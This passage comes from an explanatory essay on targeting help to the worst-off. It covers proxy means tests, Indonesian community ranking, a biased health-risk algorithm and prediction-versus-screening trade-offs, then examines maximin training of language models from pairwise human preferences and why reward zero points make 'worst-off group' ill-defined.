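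The measures may also disagree because they capture different things. Someone with a comfortable income who reports very low life satisfaction may be using the scale differently from others, or may really be miserable. If well-being consists of how people feel about their lives, this person's income cannot show that their answer is mistaken.

Comparing measures does not reveal people who are missing from all of them. The American survey excludes homeless people and people living in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. Meyer and colleagues warn that their poverty rate is too low if many of these people are extremely poor, and note that the research they criticise relied on surveys with the same omission. Missing a few thousand people has little effect on a national poverty rate, but a single missing person could be the one whose level determines the leximin ranking. An agent using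 leximin would therefore also need data from places such as shelters, prisons and nursing homes.

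## Field trials and deployed systems that target by need

The programmes in this section show how well institutions can find the neediest people from proxies, because researchers checked the selections against a better measure of need. None of the programmes uses leximin. Each serves a group, such as the poorest 30% of households or the patients with the highest risk scores, and treats everyone on the same side of its cut-off alike.

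### Proxy means tests

A welfare office in a rich country can usually check an applicant's income. In poorer countries most potential recipients work informally and have no payslips, so many governments use a proxy means test instead. An interviewer records things that are easy to see and hard to hide, such as what the walls are made of, whether the family owns a motorbike and how many children there are. A formula then turns the answers $z_{i1}, \dots, z_{ik}$ into a predicted level of consumption per head:

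$$\hat{c}_i = w_0 + w_1 z_{i1} + \dots + w_k z_{ik}.$$

The weights come from a separate survey that recorded both the answers and what each household actually consumed.

*A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) assessed proxy means tests with data from nine African countries. The standard version helps filter out people who are not poor, but it also excludes many who are, which reduces its effect on poverty.

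This is partly because calibrated predictions are less spread out than the true levels. Suppose that a fifth of households are below the poverty line, the formula explains half of the variation in consumption, and both actual and predicted consumption follow a bell curve. The formula would then place only about 12% of households below the line, and helping only those households would miss about 60% of the poor. Helping the fifth of households with the lowest predictions would miss 43%. Brown and colleagues found that methods designed with poverty in mind generally do better, such as quantile regression, which can predict a low percentile of consumption among households with given characteristics instead of the average.

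The consumption figures used to judge these tests also contain errors. *A very poor means test?* finds that these errors make the tests look better than they are when the poverty line is a fixed amount of money. With a line of $1.25 a day, correcting for the errors raises the rate of targeting mistakes by 10 to 34%. The errors make little difference when a programme aims at a fixed share of the population, such as the poorest 30%, so they seem to have little effect on the ranking of households. This is mildly encouraging for leximin, which uses only the ranking, though a ranking that is accurate around the 30% mark can still be wrong about who is worst off.

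### Ranking the neighbours in Indonesia

Neighbours may know things that a formula leaves out. For example, a proxy means test may classify a family as comfortable because it has a large house, even though its main earner has just fallen ill.

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, tested this with the Indonesian government in 640 neighbourhoods of about 54 households each. Around 30% of households were to receive a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage for a labourer. The researchers randomly assigned each neighbourhood one of three ways to choose the recipients:

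- In the proxy means test, officials collected 49 indicators from every household and selected those with the lowest predicted consumption.
- In community ranking, residents met and ranked all the households from richest to poorest.
- In the hybrid, residents ranked everyone, and officials then applied the proxy means test to the households at the bottom.

At the meetings, a facilitator hung a string across the room, drew two name cards at random and asked which household was better off. He put both cards on the string, then asked where the next household belonged, and so on until all the cards were up. The answers compare levels of well-being, the only kind of comparison leximin requires. Residents mostly agreed. The facilitator had to visit households after only two of the 431 meetings, because residents didn't know them or couldn't agree.

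Before the experiment, a survey company measured the consumption of a sample of households in each neighbourhood. The table compares the three methods with that survey, counting households as poor if they consumed less than roughly $2 per person per day. The "very poor" are the poorer half of this group, and the "middle" is the poorer half of the non-poor.

| | Proxy means test | Community | Hybrid |
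|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or excluded | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Very poor households excluded | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Other poor households excluded | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Middle households included | 23% | 30% | 28% |
| Rich households included | 13% | 16% | 15% |

The proxy means test made slightly fewer mistakes overall, mostly because it was better at classifying households near the line. The methods did about equally well among the very poor, and each passed over nearly half of them. (Errors in the consumption survey exaggerate all of these figures somewhat.)

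The formula explained 48% of the variation in consumption in the data used to fit it, a correlation of about 0.7. Within the neighbourhoods, the rank correlation between its scores and measured consumption was only 0.45, probably in part because neighbours live more similar lives than people across a whole district. If scores and consumption followed a bell curve with that correlation, the household with the lowest score out of 54 would be expected to consume about one standard deviation less than average. The eighth-poorest household would be at roughly that level, while the poorest would be 2.3 standard deviations below average. So a formula that selects the poorest third of a neighbourhood reasonably well would usually fail to identify its worst-off household.

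Fatigue may have made the community rankings less accurate. The facilitators presented households in random order, and the first household was about 5.6 percentage points less likely to be misclassified than the last, though this difference could be due to chance. If leximin were used only to find the worst-off household, the meeting would be shorter, because finding that household among 54 takes 53 comparisons, whereas a full ranking can take more than 200.

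Alatas and colleagues also looked for favouritism. In half of the neighbourhoods that held meetings, only a few local leaders could attend. Restricting attendance did not increase the error rate, and leaders and their relatives were less likely to receive money under community ranking than under the proxy means test. But people might behave differently if more than $3 were at stake.

### What the villagers meant by poverty

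Community ranking looks worse than the proxy means test only if we measure poverty by consumption. Before the experiment, the researchers also asked people to rank some of their neighbours in private and to place themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. The table shows how closely each method's ranking matched these other measures.

| Rank correlation with | Proxy means test | Community | Hybrid |
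|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per head | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| People's ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Alatas and colleagues conclude that the residents' rankings differed from the formula's mostly because residents had a different idea of poverty, rather than worse information about one another's consumption. The residents' private rankings still predicted consumption after the researchers controlled for everything in the formula, so residents had information that the formula lacked.

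To investigate this, the researchers compared households with the same consumption per head. Residents at the meetings ranked households headed by widows about 11 percentile points poorer than others. They ranked larger households as better off, presumably because people who live together share costs. They also ranked families connected to local leaders as better off, perhaps because these families can expect help in a crisis. In the private rankings, people also placed households with a serious illness, a disability or little education lower. Residents seem to have considered how much a household could earn and how well it could survive bad luck, as well as what it was consuming that month.

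Some of this could still be error. Alatas and colleagues point out that education is easier to observe than consumption, so residents may have relied on it too much. The close match with private rankings is weak evidence of accuracy, because people may hold the same mistaken opinions in private as at a meeting. The match with people's ratings of themselves is stronger evidence.

For an agent using leximin, this is mainly a disagreement about the standard of well-being. If a widow and a married couple consume the same amount per head, they are equally badly off by a consumption standard, but the widow has priority under the villagers' standard.

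Ranking by the villagers' standard had practical advantages. Community ranking drew about 0.6 comment-box complaints per neighbourhood, compared with 1.7 under the proxy means test. In an earlier national programme, protests about who was on the list had led over 2,000 village officials to refuse to take part. Community ranking also cost less, at $65 per village compared with $146, or $110 compared with $153 including the value of residents' time.

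### Health spending as a proxy for illness

An algorithm can predict its target well and still choose the wrong people if the target is a poor measure of need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. The algorithm predicted what each patient's care would cost and used the prediction as a measure of how ill they were.

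Because Black patients had less access to care, less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. At the same risk score, Black patients were therefore considerably sicker. Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that, among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

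In the first section's equation, this is a systematic error $b_i$ that makes Black patients look healthier than they are. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, in a 2020 commentary reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, observe that treatment people cannot get is by definition cheaper. In the extreme case, a seriously ill person who never sees a doctor has no medical costs and so looks like the healthiest patient, and an agent applying leximin to these scores would help that person last.

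The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to change the algorithm so that it predicted a combination of costs and active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias on one measure by 86% according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, or 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

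Researchers have since looked for ways to fix such algorithms. A later review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health and Healthcare*, found 58 relevant studies, 44 of which examined ways to reduce bias or disparities. These counts don't show how many hospitals have changed the algorithms they use.

### Better predictions or more interviews

An agency with some money to spare could improve its predictions or screen more people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare these options using the normal model from the section on statistical error. Write $V$ for the proportion of the worst-off that the agency reaches, and $R^2$ for the share of the variation in well-being that its predictions explain. Their prediction-access ratio is

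$$\text{PAR} = \frac{\text{rise in } V \text{ from screening more people}}{\text{rise in } V \text{ from a higher } R^2}.$$

If each improvement is one percentage point and the ratio is 2, screening is the better investment unless it costs more than twice as much.

Suppose an agency screens 150 of 1,000 jobseekers, hoping to find the 150 who will be unemployed longest. The table shows how many more of these 150 the agency would find with each kind of improvement, as estimated with the normal formula.

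| Variation explained now | Ten more people screened | One more point of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 15% | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 4.0 | 9.3 |

Better prediction is the better option only when $R^2$ is close to 0% or 100%. The first percentage point helps so much because ranking people depends on the correlation between predictions and true levels, which is the square root of $R^2$. Going from 0% to 1% raises the correlation from 0 to 0.1, while going from 15% to 16% raises it only from 0.387 to 0.4. When $R^2$ is close to 100%, the few remaining mistakes all involve people close to the cut-off, and the last gain in accuracy corrects all of them.

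Screening more people has an even bigger advantage over improving predictions when an agency can screen very few. If it screens only ten of the 1,000 and its predictions explain 15% of the variation, screening ten more finds about four more of the 150. Explaining one more percentage point of the variation finds only about 0.15 more, because it can only improve the choice of ten people, many of whom were already good choices.

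Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues checked these results on German records covering 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 periods of unemployment. They trained their model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015, because a real agency would have to wait to see how long people stayed out of work. To simulate better predictions, they moved each prediction part of the way towards the true outcome. Moving them about 6% of the way raises the share of variation explained from 15% to 25%.

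The results broadly matched the theory. With the trained model, screening an extra 10% of jobseekers generally helped more than explaining another 10% of the variation. When the agency started by choosing people at random, improving prediction helped more, but only if the agency could already screen about a tenth of them.

They also compared their model with a decision tree small enough to fit on one sheet of paper. The tree explained slightly less of the variation and lost between 1% and 8% of the model's value, which an agency could make up for by screening more people. But the complex model was better at distinguishing longer periods of unemployment, which matter most under a rule focused on the worst-off.

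When predictions explain 15% of the variation, the normal formula implies that an agency would have to screen about 250 out of 1,000 people to have a 75% chance of including the worst-off person. It would then need a much more accurate way to tell those 250 people apart.

### When help can do harm

This preference for screening assumes that selecting the wrong person only wastes a place. A follow-up paper, *Empirically Understanding the Value of Prediction in Allocation* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026), examines what happens when help can harm recipients. Job training can do this because people search less for work during a course. This matters little for someone who would have been unemployed for a long time anyway, but someone who would soon have found a job may take longer to find one.

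Suppose training benefits each person at high risk of long-term unemployment by $b$ and costs everyone else $h$. If a fraction $p$ of the people selected are at high risk, training does more good than harm on average when

$$p\,b > (1 - p)\,h.$$

In the German data, choosing 100 of 1,000 jobseekers at random would find 15 of the 150 at high risk. The prediction model finds 42, and perfect predictions would find 100. Since 42 of the model's choices are correct and 58 are wrong, training the 100 jobseekers it selects does net harm if $h$ is more than about 0.72 times $b$.

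When mistakes do enough harm, offering training to more people makes things worse, and better prediction becomes more valuable even if there are very few places. In one simulation, a wrong choice did twice as much harm as a right choice did good, and there were training places for 1% of jobseekers. Reducing the typical prediction error by 4% then helped as much as halving that harm.

This reasoning adds up gains and losses across people, which leximin does not do. The harm falls on people with good job prospects, so it would count for little under leximin unless it pushed somebody down among the worst-off.

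The follow-up also considers jobseekers over 35 whose records don't show their last job. They make up about 3% of cases, and their outcomes are harder to predict. A caseworker could interview each of them for an hour, or spend the same total time screening more people at four hours each. Interviewing all of them is the better use of time only if it reduces their prediction errors by at least 20%, which would make predictions for them more accurate than for the average jobseeker. But for those close to the cut-off, a reduction of less than 5% is enough, because new information is more likely to change the decision.

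### Households missing from the register in Ethiopia

The follow-up's other case study uses survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households from 2015. The researchers imagine a government that gives $100 a year to the households with the lowest predicted consumption. The government has to pay about $13 for a short survey before it can predict a household's consumption (both amounts are adjusted for local prices). Households without a survey are not eligible. In low- and middle-income countries, the median register of such surveys covers only 21% of households.

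The best way to divide the budget between surveys and payments depends on how much priority the poor get. In one version of the study, every dollar that goes to a household with below-average consumption counts equally, and dollars that go to other households count for nothing. The other version uses a standard formula in which the benefit of an extra dollar is proportional to $w^{-3}$, where $w$ is the household's consumption, so a dollar does eight times as much good for a household that consumes half as much.

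Under the $w^{-3}$ formula, accurate targeting was worth more, and it was best to spend a larger share of the budget on surveys. With budgets below about $1.5 billion, the best plan in both versions was to survey some households and leave the rest out. With larger budgets, it was best to survey everyone.

If we replace the 3 in the formula with larger and larger numbers, its rankings approach those of leximin. The study doesn't test this, but the trend suggests that a government using leximin would spend even more on surveys. A more basic reason to do so is that if the poorest household is not on the register, payments to registered households can't raise the lowest level of well-being. With 21% coverage, the chance that the poorest household is missing is 79% if registration is unrelated to poverty, and higher if the poorest are harder to reach.

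### Changing the answers to qualify

All these calculations assume that people's answers don't depend on how the agency will use them. But people who know the scoring formula can hide a motorbike, and an official can enter a lower score for a supporter.

In a 2011 study, Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found evidence of this in Colombia, where an unusual number of households began to score just below the poverty score's eligibility threshold when local officials received the scoring formula. Alatas and colleagues cite the study as a warning that manipulation can develop over time, which a one-off experiment like their own could not detect. They leave open whether manipulation would be less common where each village has a fixed number of places, so that one family's lie costs a neighbour a payment.

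A nationwide experiment in Indonesia, published in 2020, is more reassuring. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues had the government add a question about televisions to its poverty census in some provinces. In a later survey, people in those provinces reported owning fewer televisions, but television sales did not fall. Although some people apparently changed their answers, there was no sign that they gave up televisions to qualify.

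A rule that gives absolute priority to the lowest score creates a stronger incentive to cheat than a fixed cut-off does. In the first section's example, the estimates were 38 for Ana, 36 for Ben, 29 for Carla, 62 for Dev and 66 for Ewa. If everyone below 40 qualified for help, Ana, Ben and Carla would gain nothing by understating their well-being, and Dev and Ewa would have to lie by more than 20 points. But if a single benefit goes to the lowest score, Ben can get it by claiming 28. Ana can then claim 27, and Carla, who would have received the benefit if everyone had been honest, has to lie too. If everybody does this, all the scores end up at the bottom of the scale and no longer show who is worst off.

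Leximin can also reward a slightly lower score more than a rule that gives the worse-off limited extra weight. Such a rule gives the person slightly more weight, which a large enough gain to somebody else can still outweigh. Under leximin, a person who scores one point below everyone else gets complete priority, however little they gain from the help and however much others lose.

Cheating would also be harder to detect. In Colombia, the false scores stood out because they clustered just below a known threshold. Under leximin, the best lie is an extremely low score, which looks like a report from someone in desperate need. The bottom-coding described in the previous section would limit the incentive to exaggerate, since nobody gains by reporting a score below the level where the agency starts treating everyone alike.

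## Experiments that train AI systems for the worst-off group

Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to do as well as possible for the group of users they serve worst. This training applies maximin directly, but the researchers estimate how each group fares from people's choices between pairs of answers, and those choices contain no information about levels of well-being.

### Rewards learned from choices

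Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores each answer, and then train the language model to write answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, which is the model they started with.

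Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ have rewards $r(y_1)$ and $r(y_2)$, the probability that someone chooses the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}.$$

In the model, people choose an answer 73% of the time if its reward is one point higher, and 88% if two points higher. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

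The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If we add a constant to all of one group's rewards, the constant cancels and every predicted choice stays the same. So we can't learn the level of a group's rewards by collecting more comparisons. This is the arbitrary zero from the section on theorems, and changing it can reverse a leximin ranking.

For example, one group might give short answers a reward of 2 and long answers 0, while another gives short answers 1 and long answers 2. The lowest reward is 1 for short answers and 0 for long ones, so maximin favours short answers. If we add 3 to the first group's rewards, they become 5 and 3. The lowest reward is now 1 for short answers and 2 for long ones, so maximin favours long answers. The formula still predicts that the first group will choose short answers 88% of the time and the second group long answers 73% of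 the time. With any constant above 2, the first group never has the lowest reward, so training serves only the second.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. If one group writes in a language that the model handles badly, all the answers may be useless to them, but their choices only show which answer they prefer.

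### Consistent and inconsistent groups

The formula's reward units also depend on how consistently people choose. Suppose two groups care equally about the length of answers. The first prefers short answers and chooses them 98% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 4 points. The second prefers long answers but pays less attention and chooses them 88% of the time, which implies a gap of 2 points.

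We could try to fix the levels by centring each group's rewards on zero. The first group's rewards are then 2 for short answers and −2 for long ones, and the second group's are −1 and 1. The lowest reward is −1 for short answers and −2 for long ones, so maximin favours short answers. The two options would have tied if the groups had been equally consistent, so the first group's preference prevails only because its choices were more consistent.

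A group can also look inconsistent because its members disagree. If three quarters of them always choose long answers and the rest always choose short ones, the implied gap is only about 1.1 points. A reward model fitted to the whole group can't distinguish this from a mild preference that everybody shares.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained a single language model for several groups of users. Write $\pi$ for the language model, $r_u$ for the reward model of group $u$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. The objective is

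$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r_u(y)] \;-\; \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D$ measures how far the model has moved from the reference model and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. This is maximin and not leximin, because it does not break ties.

The researchers fix the number of groups in advance, and the algorithm works out which annotators belong to each. It assigns every annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each reward model on its own annotators' choices, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model, at each step finding the group with the lowest average reward and updating the model to raise that reward.

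The method is partly a response to the losses groups can face when one reward model is used for everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a lower bound on a group's loss. The bound is higher for groups with more distinctive preferences and for groups that supply less of the data.

Their first experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the preferences were for positive reviews and 20% were for short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive but long-winded reviews. With the maximin objective, its reviews were both positive and short.

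The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following a one-line instruction about what each group wanted. The algorithm sorted all the annotators into the right groups within four rounds. When one group had ten times as many annotators as the other, a single reward model correctly predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

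The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over those of the original Tulu2-7B. In the last column, the first group in each pair was the majority.

| What the group wants | Maximin | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a young pupil can understand | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Answers only a PhD student could understand | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
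| Concise answers | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Informative answers | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Friendly answers | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly answers | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Maximin training raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with the lopsided reward model. The middle column is the fairer comparison, because the grouping algorithm had also learned from equal numbers of each kind of annotator, and the gains there range from less than one point to eight. The test had only 50 prompts, so if GPT-4 judged one pair of answers per prompt, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points. Still, maximin did at least slightly better than the middle column in all six rows.

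Chakraborty and colleagues don't describe any step that puts the groups' rewards on one scale. The algorithm compares the raw averages, so an arbitrary constant added to one group's rewards can decide which group counts as worst-off. Sorting people into groups doesn't fix this, because the sorting depends on the choices each reward model predicts, and adding a constant doesn't change those predictions. In the second experiment both groups preferred the new answers to the original ones, so the constants were probably not far enough apart to make the algorithm ignore either group. Another pair of reward models fitted to the same choices might have led to a different result.

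### One constant for every party

In *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of this kind of training. They begin with an example of what pooling everyone's choices can miss. Half of the users value answers A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.9, and the other half value them at 0, 1 and 0.9. If people always choose the answer they prefer, every pair of answers splits the users equally. A pooled reward model then rates all three the same, even though C is worth 0.9 to everyone and an answer picked at random is worth 0.63 on average.

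They therefore learn a separate reward for each party, which can be a person or a group. If $V_m(\pi)$ is the average reward that party $m$ gets from model $\pi$, training can maximise one of three quantities:

- the mean of the $V_m$, which is the utilitarian objective
- their geometric mean, which is the Nash objective
- the lowest $V_m$

The first version of the paper called the last objective leximin. The 2026 revision calls it egalitarian or max-min, which is more accurate. Suppose one model gives two parties values of 2 and 12, and another gives them 4 and 4. The first has the higher mean (7 to 4) and geometric mean (4.9 to 4), but the second has the higher minimum (4 to 2).

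In the revision, each party's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features plus a constant $C_0$ that is the same for everybody:

$$R_m(y) = \theta_m \cdot \phi(y) + C_0.$$

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that $C_0$ cancels from every comparison, that changing it can change which model is best, and that their guarantees hold only for the constant chosen. But the size of $C_0$ makes no difference under the utilitarian and maximin objectives, because it raises everyone's reward equally. Maximin does depend on the assumption that all parties share the same $C_0$.

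This assumption can determine who is worst-off arbitrarily. Suppose the only feature is length in hundreds of words, and $C_0$ is 10. One party loses a point for every extra hundred words and the other gains a point. A 100-word answer gives them 9 and 11, and a 300-word answer gives them 7 and 13, so maximin selects the short answer. If we instead measure length in hundreds of words above 400, the two lengths become −3 and −1. The short answer then gives the parties 13 and 7, and the long one gives them 11 and 9, so maximin selects the long answer, even though nobody's predicted choices have changed. In a real language model, the features come from the inner layers of a neural network, where nobody chose the zero with people's well-being in mind.

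For the Nash objective, the first version instead set each party's zero at the worst available answer. Like the zero-to-one rule that Hausman discussed, this treats everyone's worst outcome as equally bad.

The theory also specifies how much data the training needs. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the trained model falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}.$$

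Here $M$ is the number of parties, $n$ the number of comparisons from each, $d$ the number of features, and $r$ the number of dimensions along which the parties' preferences vary. $C^*$ is large if some party's comparisons provide little information about the answers that the best model would give. The bound has the same form for all three objectives, and halving it takes four times as many comparisons from every party.

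Learning many parties' rewards together can save a lot of data. With 1,000 features, five shared dimensions, 10,000 parties and $\delta$ = 5%, the expression in brackets is about 54, compared with around 1,000 if each party's reward were learned separately. However, the theorem also requires $n$ to be much larger than $d$, so with 1,000 features every party would have to make many thousands of comparisons, which small groups are the least likely to supply.

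The method guards against error by scoring each candidate model on the lowest rewards consistent with the data. Under the maximin objective, a party can therefore get priority because its comparisons provide little information about the model's answers. An earlier section described a similar effect for people assessed by a short phone call.

Zhong and colleagues tested the theory on 24 invented parties, without a language model. Training for the Nash objective came closer to the best possible result than pooling did, including when they judged the results by the mean and by the minimum.

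### Gains over a reference model

Another way to remove the arbitrary constants is to subtract what each group gets from the reference model. Huang and colleagues do this for safety properties such as harmlessness. If $g$ is a learned safety score, they require

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] \ge b,$$

so the new model must beat the reference model by a margin $b$. A constant added to $g$ appears in both terms and cancels.

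The same subtraction would work for groups of people, but it compares how much each group gains instead of how well off it is. It therefore protects the group that gains least, which may not be the worst-off group. In the example below, we know two groups' true satisfaction with a model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Welsh speakers | English speakers | Smallest gain | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
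| Reference model | 20 | 80 | | 20 |
| Model A | 40 | 82 | 2 | 40 |
| Model B | 25 | 86 | 5 | 25 |

Training that maximises the smallest gain produces model B, because the English speakers, who were already at 80, gain too little from model A. Training that maximises the lowest level produces model A. The win rates against Tulu2-7B in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment have the same limitation as gains, since they measure how often each group prefers the new answers but not how good the old ones were.

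Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use a coin toss as the baseline. They consider systems that repeatedly choose between two options. If $p_z$ is the probability that the system picks the first option in decision $z$, and $g_{n,z}$ is how much more person $n$ values that option than the other, the person's welfare is the average of

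$$g_{n,z}\left(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

over all decisions. Their method maximises total welfare subject to limits on how much anyone is harmed, and protecting the person with the lowest welfare is a special case.

Under this definition, everyone is at zero when the system chooses at random. If two people disagree about the only decision to be made, favoring either one puts the other below zero, so the maximin choice is to toss a coin. With several decisions, both people can do better than that. Suppose there are two equally common decisions, and each person values their preferred option by 4 points in one and by 1 point in the other. If they disagree about both and feel strongly about different ones, letting each decide the one they care more about gives both a welfare of 0.75. The baseline makes such bargains easy to find, but it treats people in desperate and comfortable circumstances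 as equally well off before the system makes any decisions.

### What one or two choices can reveal

The methods so far assume that we can learn each group's preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews what we can learn from pairwise choices when each annotator makes only one. Suppose half the choices favour a blunt answer and half favour a tactful one. Everyone might be indifferent, or the population might be split into halves with strong, opposite preferences. One choice per person can't distinguish these cases, even though a compromise answer could be better under maximin in the second case and unnecessary in the first.

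A second choice from each person helps distinguish indifferent people from those with strong preferences. If people compare two similar pairs of answers, the choices of indifferent people will match about half the time, and those of people with strong preferences will almost always match. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences in a population. They conclude that developers could then optimise any welfare function. But maximin still requires a convention about where each person's zero lies, because adding a constant to all of one person's rewards doesn't affect their choices, however many they make.

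A reward model can also misrepresent preferences that everyone shares, because it has to score all answers with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, for a broad family of training methods that includes Bradley–Terry with linear rewards, the model can give a higher reward to an answer that every annotator considers worse. The same could happen within a group, so maximin training could make the group worse off while raising its recorded reward.

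### The Sign Estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that, with linear rewards and normally distributed features, standard training of a single reward model gives each person's preferences a weight equal to the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the person chooses the first of two answers. This weight falls as people choose more consistently, from 0.25 for someone who chooses at random to about 0.01 for someone who is 99% sure. As a person's preferences get stronger, their influence on the reward model levels off, while the amount they stand to gain or lose keeps growing.

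In one of their examples, this badly hurts a minority. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 point from a new option and the other 30% lose 10 points. On average, people lose 2.3 points. But the majority chooses the new option 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so the new option gets about 51% of all choices. Standard training therefore gives it the higher reward.

The Sign Estimator scores a reward model only by whether it ranks the chosen answer higher, whereas standard training uses the probability the model predicts for each choice. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the order of average utilities if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The example is not symmetric, since a few people lose a lot and many gain a little, so the Sign Estimator would also rank the new option higher.

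To test the method, the researchers used 200 simulated people based on long interviews with real Americans. For 43,834 pairs of answers, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each person was to prefer one answer to the other. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each person, generated choices from these functions, and tried to recover the average preference from those choices. With 200,000 choices, the standard reward model got the true average preference wrong on about 13% of pairs (12% according to the abstract), and the Sign Estimator got it wrong on just under 8%.

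They also tried the grouping algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF. With two groups, it did better than a single reward model, but its performance got worse with three or five, possibly because each group then had less data. The Sign Estimator beat it in every case. The test measured how well grouping recovers the average preference and did not involve the maximin step.

The Sign Estimator cannot replace maximin training, because it targets average utility. Developers also could not apply it to each group and compare the results, because with linear rewards it recovers only the direction of a group's preferences. That direction ranks the answers but does not set a zero point or a unit for utility.

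### Satisfaction with answers and well-being

All of these experiments measure how well a system's behaviour matches people's preferences, not how well their lives are going. In the MaxMin-RLHF experiment, the group that gets priority could be the one that wants answers only a PhD student can follow. Its members would be the worst served by the model, but they might be better off than everyone else in most other ways.

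The difference matters even more when a system allocates something that people need. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate their method with people's preferences about kidney allocation and charitable food distribution. They calculate welfare for the people who stated these preferences, so the worst-off person in the kidney case is the participant whose opinions the system follows least, who may be healthy. Leximin would have to take the patients' own levels of well-being as input to give priority to the sickest patient.

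Preferences about answers might still be a useful proxy for well-being in some settings. If people depend on a model for medical or legal advice, the quality of its answers could greatly affect their lives. But feedback collected only from a model's users leaves out people with no internet access, just as a household survey leaves out people who are homeless.

The simulated people may also be inaccurate. Each of the 200 was based on an interview with about 500 questions. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models, given some of a person's answers, predicted others with about 88% accuracy. This average can hide large errors about unusual people, and the worst-off are often unusual. In the 200-person experiment, the estimated probabilities for two randomly chosen people differed by only 10 percentage points on average. Aouad and colleagues think the set of answers limited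 the differences. If simulated people are also more alike than real ones, the differences between the worst-off and everyone else will look smaller than they are, as they do in other predictions from a proxy.
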